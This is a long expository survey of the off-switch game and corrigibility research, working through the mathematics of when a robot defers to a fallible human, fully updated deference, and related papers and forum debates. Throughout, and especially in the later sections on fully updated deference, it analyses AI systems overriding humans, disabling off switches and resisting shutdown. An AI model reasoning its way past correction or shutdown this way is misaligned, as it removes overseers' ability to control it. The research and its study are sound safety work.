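| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.28 | 0.0004 |

The incentive falls by a factor of about 1,000 from the top row to the bottom. It stays above 0 because a bell curve always leaves some probability on the other side of 0, so the theorem applies however confident the robot is. But a robot whose mean is three standard deviations above 0 expects 3.0004 from deferring and 3 from acting. If waiting for the human's answer reduced the payoff by more than 0.0004, the robot would do better to act without asking. The theorem guarantees that the incentive is positive, but not that it is larger than any loss from deferring that the model leaves out.

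Increasing the spread σ raises Δ. With μ fixed at 1, Δ is about 0.004 if σ is ½, 0.083 if σ is 1, and 0.40 if σ is 2. The plots in the paper show both trends, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the incentive is stronger the more uncertain the robot is about its objective. That is right for normal priors with a fixed mean, but the robot with equal odds on +10 and +1,010 shows that it doesn't hold for every prior. For any prior, adding random noise to U without changing its mean can never lower Δ, by Jensen's inequality, though it may leave Δ at 0.

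The formula for G is older than the off-switch game. In *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s and say it is usually used to calculate the value of perfect information in a choice between two options. Their example is a Canadian trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. After they converted health gains into money at $50,000 for a year of life in full health, triple-inhaler therapy came out $2,668 per patient worse than single-inhaler therapy, with a standard deviation of $4,645. With these numbers, the formula for Δ gives about $820 per patient as the value of knowing for certain which therapy is better.

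The trial also tested a double-inhaler therapy, and including it as a third option raises the value to $1,019. Lee and colleagues had to derive a new, much longer formula for three options, and they believe that no such formula exists for an arbitrary number. The basic off-switch game avoids this problem because the robot has only one action to propose.

### Why lightning gives no such incentive

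Suppose that the human allows the action with a fixed probability q, whether it would help or harm her. She gives the robot no positive reason to defer, just like the switch that lightning might set off. Deferring is worth qE[U], so Δ is −(1 − q)E[U] if the mean of U is positive and −q|E[U]| if it is negative. Δ is at most 0, and it equals 0 if the mean is 0 or if she always does what the robot would have done without her.

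In the hotel example, the value of asking depends on the person Rob asks. With the prior between −40 and 60, Alice turns down his proposal 40% of the time. If Rob instead sent the request through a faulty booking system that rejects 40% of requests at random, it would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to him, so he would do better to bypass the system and collect 10. Alice says no just as often as the system, but asking her is worth 18.

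The difference of 12 is the *covariance* between her decision and U, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For any human, rational or not,

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U).

The product on the right is what the robot would get from a random switch that allowed the action equally often. The covariance is what it gains because the human's decision depends on U. In Alice's case they are 6 and 12. Subtracting max(E[U], 0) from both sides gives

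Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − |E[U]| × (the chance that she overrules the robot).

For Alice, Δ is 12 − 10 × 0.4 = 8, as before. The faulty booking system has a covariance of 0, so only the subtracted term remains and Δ is −4. The second theorem of the 2016 paper splits Δ in the same way for a normal prior and a human who may make mistakes.

In the 2017 conference version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it "crucial" that the human chooses according to her utility. They warned that treating her as an ordinary part of the environment amounts to replacing her with a chance event. They thought Soares and colleagues had essentially done this in the shutdown problem, where the model gave the agent no reason to connect the button press with whether its plan was good. This would explain why the earlier work could do no better than indifference.

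### When the robot is certain

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. Suppose it is sure that U has the value u, and believes that she would allow the action with probability π(u). Deferring is worth π(u) × u, so

- if u is positive, Δ = π(u)u − u = −(1 − π(u))u;
- if u is negative, Δ = π(u)u − 0 = −π(u)|u|.

The paper prints the expressions for these two cases the wrong way round but draws the right conclusion. In both cases, Δ is at most 0. It equals 0 only if the human is certain to make the right decision, allowing the action when u is positive and stopping it when u is negative. The paper states this as Corollary 1: if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. The trivial exception is u = 0, where every choice has the same utility.

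So a robot that is certain what an action is worth to a rational human is indifferent between asking her and deciding for itself, because it expects her to choose exactly what it would have chosen. If there is any chance that she will make a mistake, the robot prefers not to ask. Suppose Rob is sure the hotel is worth 10 to Alice but thinks there is a 5% chance that she will turn it down by accident. Asking is worth 9.5 and booking is worth 10, so Rob books without asking. It would do the same if the chance were 1%.

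Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not find this surprising. If the robot knows what is best for the human and can do everything she can, it ought to prevent her mistakes. But the calculation uses only the robot's beliefs, which could be wrong if somebody built it with a prior that doesn't match the world. If Alice knows that the hotel is worth −40 to her but Rob is certain that it is worth 10, Rob will treat her refusal as an accident and have the same incentive to book without asking as it would if it were right.

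## A human who makes mistakes, 2017 to 2025

A robot that is certain of U won't defer to anyone who might make a mistake, but an uncertain robot has to weigh the human's mistakes against its own. Two quantities from the proof of Theorem 1, G and L, make this comparison exact. G is the expected gain from the action if every harmful case counts as 0, and L is the expected loss if every helpful case counts as 0. A robot deciding alone expects to lose the smaller of the two through its mistakes.

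The human can go wrong by stopping an action that would have helped or by allowing one that does harm. Let M be the expected cost of both:

M = E[(1 − π(U)) max(U, 0)] + E[π(U) max(−U, 0)].

Deferring to someone who never erred would be worth G, so deferring to this human is worth G − M. Deciding alone is worth G − min(G, L). The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = min(G, L) − M.

The robot therefore defers if it expects her mistakes to reduce utility less than its own would. This holds for every prior with a finite mean and every pattern of mistakes, but calculating M requires a model of how people err.

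### A human who errs less when more is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a *noisily rational* human, who sometimes gets unimportant decisions wrong but seldom gets important ones wrong. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures the noise in her choices and has the same units as U. When U is 0, she is equally likely to allow the action or stop it. She chooses wrongly 27% of the time if the size of U equals β, 12% of the time if it is twice β, and less than 1% of the time if it is five times β. She becomes rational as β shrinks towards 0, and her probability of choosing wrongly approaches 50% as β grows without limit.

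Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The robot would act on its own, with an expected utility of 8. Its mistakes would cost 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, which is also its incentive to defer to a rational human. Both outcomes are equally far from 0, so a noisily rational human has the same chance e of a mistake in either case, and each mistake costs 10. Hence

Δ = 1 − 10e.

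If β is 2, she errs 0.67% of the time and Δ is about +0.93. If β is 5, she errs 11.9% of the time and Δ is about −0.19, so the robot acts without asking. Δ is zero at a β of about 4.6, where she errs 10% of the time, as often as the robot would if it acted without asking.

### Theorem 2

With a normal prior, the stakes vary from case to case, and so does her chance of a mistake. The robot's incentive to defer is still the covariance between her decision and U, minus |μ| times the chance that she overrules it, where μ is the mean of U. Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the covariance for a normal prior with standard deviation σ. It relies on Stein's lemma, an identity that takes two steps to prove.

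1. Let p(u) be the height of the bell curve at u. Its slope is p′(u) = −(u − μ)p(u)/σ², so (u − μ)p(u) = −σ²p′(u).
2. Multiply both sides by π(u) and integrate over all u. The left side becomes E[(U − μ)π(U)], which is the covariance. Integration by parts turns the right side into σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π, because the bell curve falls to 0 at both ends.
3. It follows that E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. This is the value of deferring.
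4. Now subtract max(μ, 0), the value of deciding alone. If μ is positive, μE[π(U)] − μ equals −μ times the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μE[π(U)] is −|μ| times the probability that she allows it. In both cases she has overruled the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction.

The result is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

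The last step of the paper's proof sketch gives the wrong sign of μ for each of its two cases, but the formula is right.

As before, the subtracted term is the robot's loss from random corrections, and the other term is its gain from a human whose decision depends on U. The slope π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as it gets better. If the slope were negative on average, so that she tended to allow the worse actions, the robot would never have a reason to defer. For a rational human, the slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump from "stop" to "allow", and the gain term becomes σφ(μ/σ), as in the formula for that case.

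For the noisily rational human, π′ = π(1 − π)/β. This derivative is small when β is large, because her choice then depends only weakly on U. It is also small when she almost always gives the same answer whatever the robot proposes, because an answer that hardly varies carries little information.

These are the values for a mean of 1 and a β of 1:

| Standard deviation of U (σ) | σ²E[π′(U)] | \|μ\| Pr(correction) | Δ | Δ with a rational human |
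|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | +0.210 | 0.396 |

The chance of a correction changes little from row to row, but the first term grows more than tenfold. In the top row, the robot has good reason to think that most corrections are mistakes. In the bottom row, the robot's estimate is poor enough that her noisy opinion improves on it.

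Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary where Δ is 0. For a mean of 1 and a β of 1, it lies at a σ of about 1.4. With less uncertainty than that, the robot acts without asking. For a mean of −1, the boundary is the same, but below it the robot switches itself off. When the mean is exactly 0, the subtracted term vanishes and the robot defers however noisy the human is, because it expects the same value from acting as from switching itself off.

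Their example of a robot on the wrong side of the boundary is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would struggle to understand a fault, let alone respond to it properly. They wrote that offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, and they noted that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

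### A human who errs at a constant rate

Neth used a simpler model, in which the signal that reaches the robot is wrong with probability ε regardless of the stakes. The robot might mishear "yes" as "no" over a bad connection. In the hotel example, even with a perfect connection, Alice might lie to Rob about what she wants, deceive herself about it, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons.

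Each mistake costs |U|, the size of the gain missed or the harm done, so M = εE|U|. Since E|U| = G + L, the incentive to defer is

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

If the mean of U is positive, L is the smaller of the two, and deferring is best only if

ε < L/(G + L) = E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|.

The right side is the share of the total stakes that comes from the harmful cases. It is always less than half for a robot that would act on its own. If the mean is negative, G replaces L in the numerator.

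Neth applied this model to the confident version of the hotel example, where Rob's prior for U is uniform between −10 and 90. L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Rob thinks Alice's answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, asking is worth 39.68 to him and booking straight away is worth 40. Her accidental refusals of good hotels lower the expected value of asking by 0.81, while her accidental approvals of bad ones lower it by 0.01.

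The limit depends heavily on how confident Rob is:

| Range of Rob's prior | Probability that Alice would like the hotel | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 0.01% |

In the last row, if Rob thinks Alice answers wrongly more than about once in 10,000 times, he books without asking her. Neth anticipated the complaint that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic, and replied that a similar example exists for any rate above zero if Rob is confident enough.

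Designers could try to build Rob so that he ignores the possibility of a misleading answer. Neth doubts this would always be feasible, and argues that it would cripple an assistant in tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### Why high stakes help in one model and not the other

The two models can give very different results for the same choice. Multiplying the stakes of the earlier gamble between +10 and −10 by ten makes U either +100 or −100. If the human errs 12% of the time regardless of the stakes, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is −0.2 in the small gamble and −2 in the large one. A noisily rational human with a β of 5 errs about as often in the small gamble but almost never in the large one, where Δ is very close to +10.

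If the human's error rate is constant, multiplying every utility by the same positive number multiplies Δ by that number, so its sign doesn't change. If she is noisily rational, the expected loss from her mistakes is |U|/(1 + exp(|U|/β)). This loss rises at first as the stakes increase, then falls because mistakes become so rare, and it never exceeds about 0.28β. The expected loss from the robot's own mistakes has no such limit, so if the stakes are high enough, a robot whose prior includes both helpful and harmful outcomes will defer to her.

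Whether Rob should ask Alice also depends on which hotels she gets wrong. If Alice is noisily rational with a β of 6.5 in the confident hotel example, she gives the wrong answer 7.7% of the time, more than six times the limit for a constant error rate. Rob still does slightly better by asking, because most of her mistakes concern hotels that she would neither like nor dislike very much.

The constant rate seems to describe a bad phone line better, and probably the toddler too. A child who can't recognize a brake failure doesn't get better at it because the crash would be worse. Noisy rationality suits an adult who can see what is at stake and takes more care when the stakes are higher. It is less convincing for a large, complicated plan, where the consequences matter more but are harder to judge. Researchers still use both models. For example, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving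 AI* (2026) analyses a robot that assumes people are either noisily rational or *ε-greedy*, which usually means that they choose at random with probability ε and otherwise choose the best option. There, the chance of a human mistake gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation.

### Other patterns of error

People may also be better at recognizing good proposals than bad ones, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues allowed for this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and also dropped the assumption of a normal prior. They objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players. So they modeled a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is drawn at random, so that with some probability she maximizes U and otherwise she maximizes −U.

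In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) called this counterintuitive, since hardly anyone tries to make things as bad as possible. With only two options, though, the calculation is the same, because the wrong option is also the worst one.

Wängberg and colleagues concluded that five numbers determine what the robot should do. These are the probability that the action would help, the average gain if it helps, the average loss if it harms, and the human's reliability in each of the two cases. Deferring beats acting if

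(chance of harm) × (chance she stops a harmful action) × (average loss)

is greater than

(chance of benefit) × (chance she stops a helpful action) × (average gain).

This is the right comparison, although the printed theorem has a slip in one term that does not appear in the proof. The comparison shows that a robot that would otherwise act loses nothing by deferring to someone who approves too readily. Only mistaken refusals can give it a reason to bypass that person. In the confident example, Rob's incentive to ask is still +0.25 if Alice approves every good hotel and half of the bad ones, and 0 if she approves everything.

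The five numbers are sufficient only if the human's reliability depends on whether the action is good or bad, and not on how good or bad it is. Wängberg and colleagues presented them as sufficient for any human whose errors depend on U, but the noisily rational Alice with a β of 6.5 is a counterexample. She wrongly refuses 5% of the good hotels and wrongly approves 32% of the bad ones. Putting these rates into the comparison gives an incentive of about −1.7, when the true value is about +0.02. The error arises because the comparison gives her the same chance of refusing a wonderful hotel as a barely acceptable one. Replacing the average gain and loss with averages over the cases where she stops the action would correct this.

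### Learning what the human wants from her choices

Benavoli and colleagues asked what happens if the robot's uncertainty comes from data instead of being assumed at the start. They modelled the problem as a *signalling game*, in which a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. In their example, the human is trying to make a good risotto, and her message is a list of comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate how much she would like any amount. It can then use a new recipe, stay with her current one, or propose the new one and let her choose.

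Her mistakes come from random noise that she adds to the utility of each recipe before comparing them. The noise affects the comparisons in her message as well as her final decision. U is now the utility of the new recipe minus that of the old one. Suppose that after reading the message the robot has a normal posterior for U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in her comparison. Their formula for the value of deferring then leads to

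Δ = (σ²/t)φ(μ/t) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/t), where t = √(σ² + τ²).

With no noise, t equals σ and the formula is the same as for a rational human. If μ and σ are both 1, the incentive falls from 0.083 without noise to 0 when τ is about 0.88, and to −0.02 when τ is 1.

As in the 2016 paper, a robot that is certain of U never defers to a human who may err, so Benavoli and colleagues concluded that if the human is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary for deference. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however. In the case that matters most in practice, where the robot is uncertain and the human is fallible, they showed only that the robot should defer if deferring has the higher expected utility.

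Benavoli and colleagues also simulated the game 1,000 times, with 30 noisy comparisons in each message. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and it made little difference which of three approximations they used. The first result was guaranteed, because a robot that treats its best estimate as certain meets the condition under which deferring is never optimal. But it applies to many machine-learning systems, which produce a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. The researchers advise against building assistants that way.

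Another version models limited judgement without random noise. The human can't tell two recipes apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold, and may then decline to choose between them. The conclusion about uncertainty is similar. A robot that is certain of her utility function still has no reason to ask her about differences too small for her to notice, although it loses nothing by asking about larger ones.

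A person can look error-prone without making any errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who judges options by two standards and has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may favour one standard today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as noise, and the apparent noise will be greatest where her two standards conflict most. If the robot is also certain what that function is, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her answer that she can't compare the options. They point out that developers usually don't offer that answer when they collect preference data for language models.

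### Should a robot defer to someone who is likely to be wrong?

One response to all of these results is that the robot is behaving well. If Alice's refusal is probably a slip, the robot serves her preferences better by overriding it than by deferring. A referee raised this objection to Neth. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They wrote that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which learns her preferences from those orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational.

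Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally given his prior, and that an outsider would have no complaint about his reasoning if that prior is reasonable. But it may not be. People proposed the off-switch game because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what humans want, and a robot that always deferred would have made one unnecessary. Once Alice can make mistakes, whether Rob defers depends on his prior, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior over human preferences is any easier to write down than a correct reward function.

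In the hotel example, Rob asks a rational Alice under any of the three priors in the table above, even if two of them are badly wrong. If he thinks her answers are wrong 2% of the time, he asks under the first prior and books without asking under the other two. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel, with a utility of −40. The first prior barely includes that value and the other two exclude it, so the two versions of Rob that are most mistaken about her are the ones that don't ask. The error rate is also Rob's estimate, so Alice can't make him defer by being more careful unless he comes to believe that she is.

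Neth then considers a higher-stakes example from Russell. Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. He is fairly confident that people would accept this, and thinks there is a small chance that he would misread their answer, so he goes ahead without asking. Under a constant error rate, the higher stakes give him no more reason to ask, because the limit on ε stays the same. If Rob believed that people were noisily rational, the same stakes would give him a strong reason to ask. Whether he asks could therefore depend on which model of human error his designers chose.

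Neth argues that even if such a robot deferred in almost every case, a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common among people to assume that failures would be rare. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey. For now, they recommend designs that err on the side of obedience, because a robot's models of people are almost certain to contain errors.

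## Learning from the human or obeying the human, from 2017

Deferring gives a robot information about U but takes away its power to choose differently afterwards. The theorem on free information covers only the gain in information, because its proof assumes the decision-maker can still ignore what it learns.

### Listening and deferring

A robot *listens* if it observes the human's decision but keeps the power to choose afterwards. It could plan to do whatever she says, which has the same expected value as deferring, or plan to ignore her and do what it would have done alone. Since it can take whichever plan is best, listening never has a lower expected value than deferring or deciding alone. Deferring, however, can have a lower expected value than deciding alone. Neth concludes that the link between valuing information and deferring is weaker than the 2016 paper suggested.

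If π(U) is again the probability that the human allows the action, the values are

Deferring = E[π(U)U],

Listening = max(E[π(U)U], 0) + max(E[(1 − π(U))U], 0).

In the second line, the first term covers the cases where she approves and the second covers those where she refuses. The two lines differ only if the robot would overrule her, either because U is still negative on average after she approves or still positive on average after she refuses.

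Neth's confident hotel case, with Rob's prior for U uniform between −10 and 90, is an example of the latter. If Alice's answer has a 2% chance of misleading him (ε = 0.02), deferring is worth 39.68 and booking outright is worth 40. Suppose Rob listens instead and hears a refusal, which happens 11.6% of the time. He now thinks there is an 84.5% chance that Alice really would dislike the hotel. But a bad booking would cost her only 5 on average, and a good one would be worth 45, so booking is still worth

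0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ +2.8.

Rob therefore books the hotel even though he thinks Alice's refusal is probably genuine. He would also book if she approved, so listening is worth 40, the same as booking without asking. Neth calls this kind of incentive "cold comfort", because Rob doesn't mind hearing her answer but won't act on it.

In the one-shot game, listening to a rational human is worth the same as deferring to her, because the robot never has a reason to overrule her. Even when the human is fallible, a robot that hears only a single yes or no gains little by listening instead. Unless Alice tends to answer the wrong way round, Rob's best plan is always to obey both answers or to ignore both. If he also has some sign of how reliable an answer is, listening can be worth more than any alternative. Suppose the phone line is clear half the time, and Alice's answer is then always right. The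 other half of the time the line is so bad that Rob hears "yes" or "no" at random, and he can tell which kind of line he has. Deferring on every call is worth ½ × 40.5 + ½ × 20 = 30.25. Listening is worth ½ × 40.5 + ½ × 40 = 40.25, because Rob follows a clear answer and books after an unclear one. A robot therefore gains more from keeping the final choice when it is better at judging when to trust the human.

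### A robot that learns from orders

Milli and colleagues' 2017 paper calls its model a *supervision POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with many steps in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. At each step in this model, the human orders the robot to take an action. The robot sees the order and the state of the world, then decides for itself what to do. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, which for a car might include speed and comfort. The human knows the weights, called θ, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

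The theorems use a simplified, repeated game in which the robot's action has no effect on the next situation, so the robot never has to sacrifice reward now to learn more for later. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot, which follows every order, with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate. A robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it expects compared with following the order.

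By their Theorem 1, the best possible robot uses the posterior mean of θ as its estimate, and its autonomy advantage is never negative in any round. This is because an action's expected reward, given the orders so far, is its features weighted by the posterior mean. The ordered action is one of those available, so the best available action has at least as high an expected reward. This is the theorem on free information again, with obeying as the option that remains open.

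The best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational (Theorem 3), for a reason similar to that in the one-shot case. If she is rational, her latest order is the best action under every θ the robot still considers possible, so it is also best on average. If she sometimes errs and the robot's prior includes the true θ, the robot will eventually learn θ and can then do better by not following her mistaken orders. By Theorem 2, any inferring robot whose estimate converges on the true θ will, in the long run, follow her orders only when they are optimal, and so avoid all the losses that obeying her mistaken orders would cause.

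To see the trend in a small example, suppose Alice always wants the same drink at breakfast, either coffee or tea, but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. The robot first treats the two drinks as equally likely. It then makes the drink she more likely wants, given all her orders so far, and follows the latest order if there is a tie.

| Morning | How often the robot follows the order | How often Alice gets the drink she wants |
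|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 94.2% |
| In the long run | 80% | 100% |

If Alice orders coffee on the first two mornings and tea on the third, the robot makes coffee, which is the right choice 80% of the time.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, in which a noisily rational human gave the orders. As the robot learned, its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum and it obeyed less often, until it followed only her optimal orders. A less rational human had more to gain from the robot in the end, but the gain came more slowly because her orders were weaker evidence about θ.

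The simulated robot used the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, and ignored any prior. Theorem 4 supports this choice. If some θ would make the human's first order the best action, this robot follows it, provided its designers set a large enough limit on the size of the weights. It therefore obeys the first order whenever any other inferring robot would. The theoretically optimal robot may disobey it, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. Milli and colleagues wanted a robot to give people the benefit of the doubt early on, but the theorem covers only the first order.

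If stopping is one of the available actions in this model, the robot weighs an order to stop like any other evidence. The more it has already learned, the less one more order can change its beliefs.

A listening robot can also be impossible to correct within the time available. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a third and the robot adds the fourth. She wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or another shape that needs both at the side. The robot assumes that she places her block as if she were working alone. Under that assumption, if she wants the L, she is equally likely to start with either position, so a block at the side is only twice as likely when she wants the other shape as when she wants the L.

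Suppose the robot starts 75% sure that she wants the L. If she puts her block at the side, the robot is still 60% sure, so it puts the last block on top and completes the L. If she puts her block on top, only the L remains possible, so the robot completes it by putting the last block at the side. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure that she wants the L, she will get an L whatever she does, and being more rational won't help her.

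Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L could have shown this by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. A fully rational human can correct this robot whatever it believes at the start. They also argue that it responds more to what people do even if they don't intend their moves as signals. In either case, she still depends on the robot's interpretation. A switch that the robot couldn't overrule would have stopped the wrong shape without any inference about what she meant.

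### How learning uses up the incentive

In the 2016 game, the robot faces one decision with whatever uncertainty it has at the start, and it can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this important limit at the end of their paper. If the robot had other sources of information, they wrote, it might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

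The robot with equal odds on +60 and −40 expects 30 if it defers to a rational human. If it could also learn U from old emails without losing any utility, it would expect the same 30 from disabling the switch, reading the emails and choosing for itself, so it would be indifferent between keeping the switch and disabling it. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 25, and the robot does better by disabling the switch and reading the emails.

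Even incomplete information from other sources weakens the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot's prior for U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the robot makes n independent observations of U, each with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. If the observations leave the mean at 1, the standard deviation falls to 1/√(1 + n), and the incentive to defer changes as follows.

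| Observations | Standard deviation of U | Δ with a rational human | Δ with a human who errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | +0.072 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.025 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | −0.010 |

With a rational human, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks towards 0 as it makes more observations, but stays positive. With a human who errs one time in a hundred, the incentive has turned negative by the third observation, even though her error rate has not changed. The robot deciding alone would be wrong more often than she is, about 2.3% of the time, but only when little is at stake. Its mistakes would therefore reduce expected utility by about 0.004, compared with 0.010 for hers.

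A robot can also stop learning while it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the utility functions it considers possible. For this reason, a contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argued that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known version of this objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. It concerns a much more capable system than Rob. The system is unsure which of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is its true target, and gives each a probability of one third. Each function assigns values to whole outcomes, whereas U in the off-switch game is a single number. No outcome is close to the best under all three functions. People know which function is right, and if the system were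 shut down, they would do fairly well by that function on their own.

The system at first pursues mainly U₁. When it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button, it concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. Suppose the best outcome it could reach under either of these functions scores 100 under that function and 0 under the other. Suppose also that the best compromise scores 55 under both, and that people working alone would reach 60 under whichever is right. The system then has these options.

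| Option | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Among the first five options, shutting down is best because people, though far less capable than the system here, know what to aim for. This argument for deference depends on the compromise between the candidate functions being poor. If the two remaining functions counted only paperclips and only staples, the system could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score higher than anything people would do. The Arbital entry acknowledges that a realistic system would have many more than three candidates, so no compromise would suit them all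 and shutting down would look better.

The sixth option undoes this. It uses people as a source of information and leaves the choice with the system, so it is listening on a much larger scale. Learning doesn't have to be perfect. If the system expects to identify the right function with probability q, and would score 0 for a wrong one, the sixth option beats shutting down whenever q is above 0.6.

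The rest of the argument follows in three steps.

1. Once the system has learned all it can about its target, people have nothing left to tell it, so it has no further reason to defer to them.
2. A system that can predict this will take it into account from the start. At the moment when the programmers approach the button, it already expects 100 from avoiding shutdown and 60 from accepting it. Its present uncertainty therefore doesn't make it accept shutdown even now.
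3. Any uncertainty that remains after all this learning averages out, leaving the system with what amounts to one fixed utility function, which the entry calls T. If T differs from what people want, they face the same conflict as with a system that had T from the beginning. The system will also resist any attempt to change the rule by which it learns.

Trying to block the sixth option by making the system believe that it can't learn which function is right would undermine the case for shutting down. That case relied on people behaving differently, and suitably, depending on which function is right, and if they do, the system can learn from watching them. If they would behave the same way in every case and still do well, the system could probably find a single plan that does even better in every case. If what they do has no connection with the right function, the system has no reason to leave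 matters to them.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he had struggled with the argument for a long time before reducing it to a short dialogue. In the dialogue, a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans say it should let them shut it down, because they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks what the colour is, they answer "red", and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

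### Is "keep observing" just another action?

Alexander's post also records a short exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the off-switch theorem already covers the sixth option, which is to do nothing and keep observing. By the usual proof, he said, announcing this action and letting the human decide is at least as good as simply taking it. He could imagine people objecting if the machine were using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, but he saw no problem with observing if it were guaranteed to be harmless.

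The proof applies to any action, including a plan that lasts for years, but it requires the human to be rational. It also shows a positive incentive to ask only if the robot thinks the action might be worse than switching off. The system in the example has no such doubt, because the sixth option is better than shutdown by 40 under both U₂ and U₃. A rational human with either utility function would let it continue. If the programmers press the button anyway, either they are making a mistake or the right utility function isn't among the three. The system gave the second explanation a probability of 0 before it started, so it concludes that the programmers are making a mistake.

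Russell objected that this argument starts with a machine that is certain of a very bad utility function, which could happen only if somebody gave it a prior that excluded the true one. A machine with a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Suppose the system also allows a 1% chance that people want something else entirely, which would make continuing 1,000 worse than shutting down. Its programmers would certainly press the button in that case, and would press it by mistake 5% of the time otherwise. Accepting their decision prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and gives up about 0.99 × 0.05 × 40 ≈ 2. The system therefore defers, even though it could keep learning if it didn't.

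But if later evidence reduces that 1% to 0.1%, accepting their decision prevents an expected loss of only 1 and still gives up about 2. The system would then assign a 98% probability to a button press being a mistake, and would carry on. A wider prior delays the point at which the system stops deferring, but does not prevent it. Yudkowsky similarly answered Russell that a machine does not need to become certain before it stops exploring and starts acting on what it has learned. It will do so once it expects further evidence to be worth less than what it gives up to gather it, and it can foresee that point.

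### If the machine has learned the right target

Many people who accept the argument don't find it alarming. A participant in *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, another LessWrong discussion, wanted an AI that does good things and wrote that "Fully updated deference is not a sine qua non." Another participant, in the discussion about expected information gain, thought it would be fine if a system had a good distribution over utility functions and still prevented people from shutting it down, and called such a system "aligned but not corrigible". The breakfast robot gives some support to this view, because by the time it ignores a fifth of Alice's orders, she gets the right drink every day.

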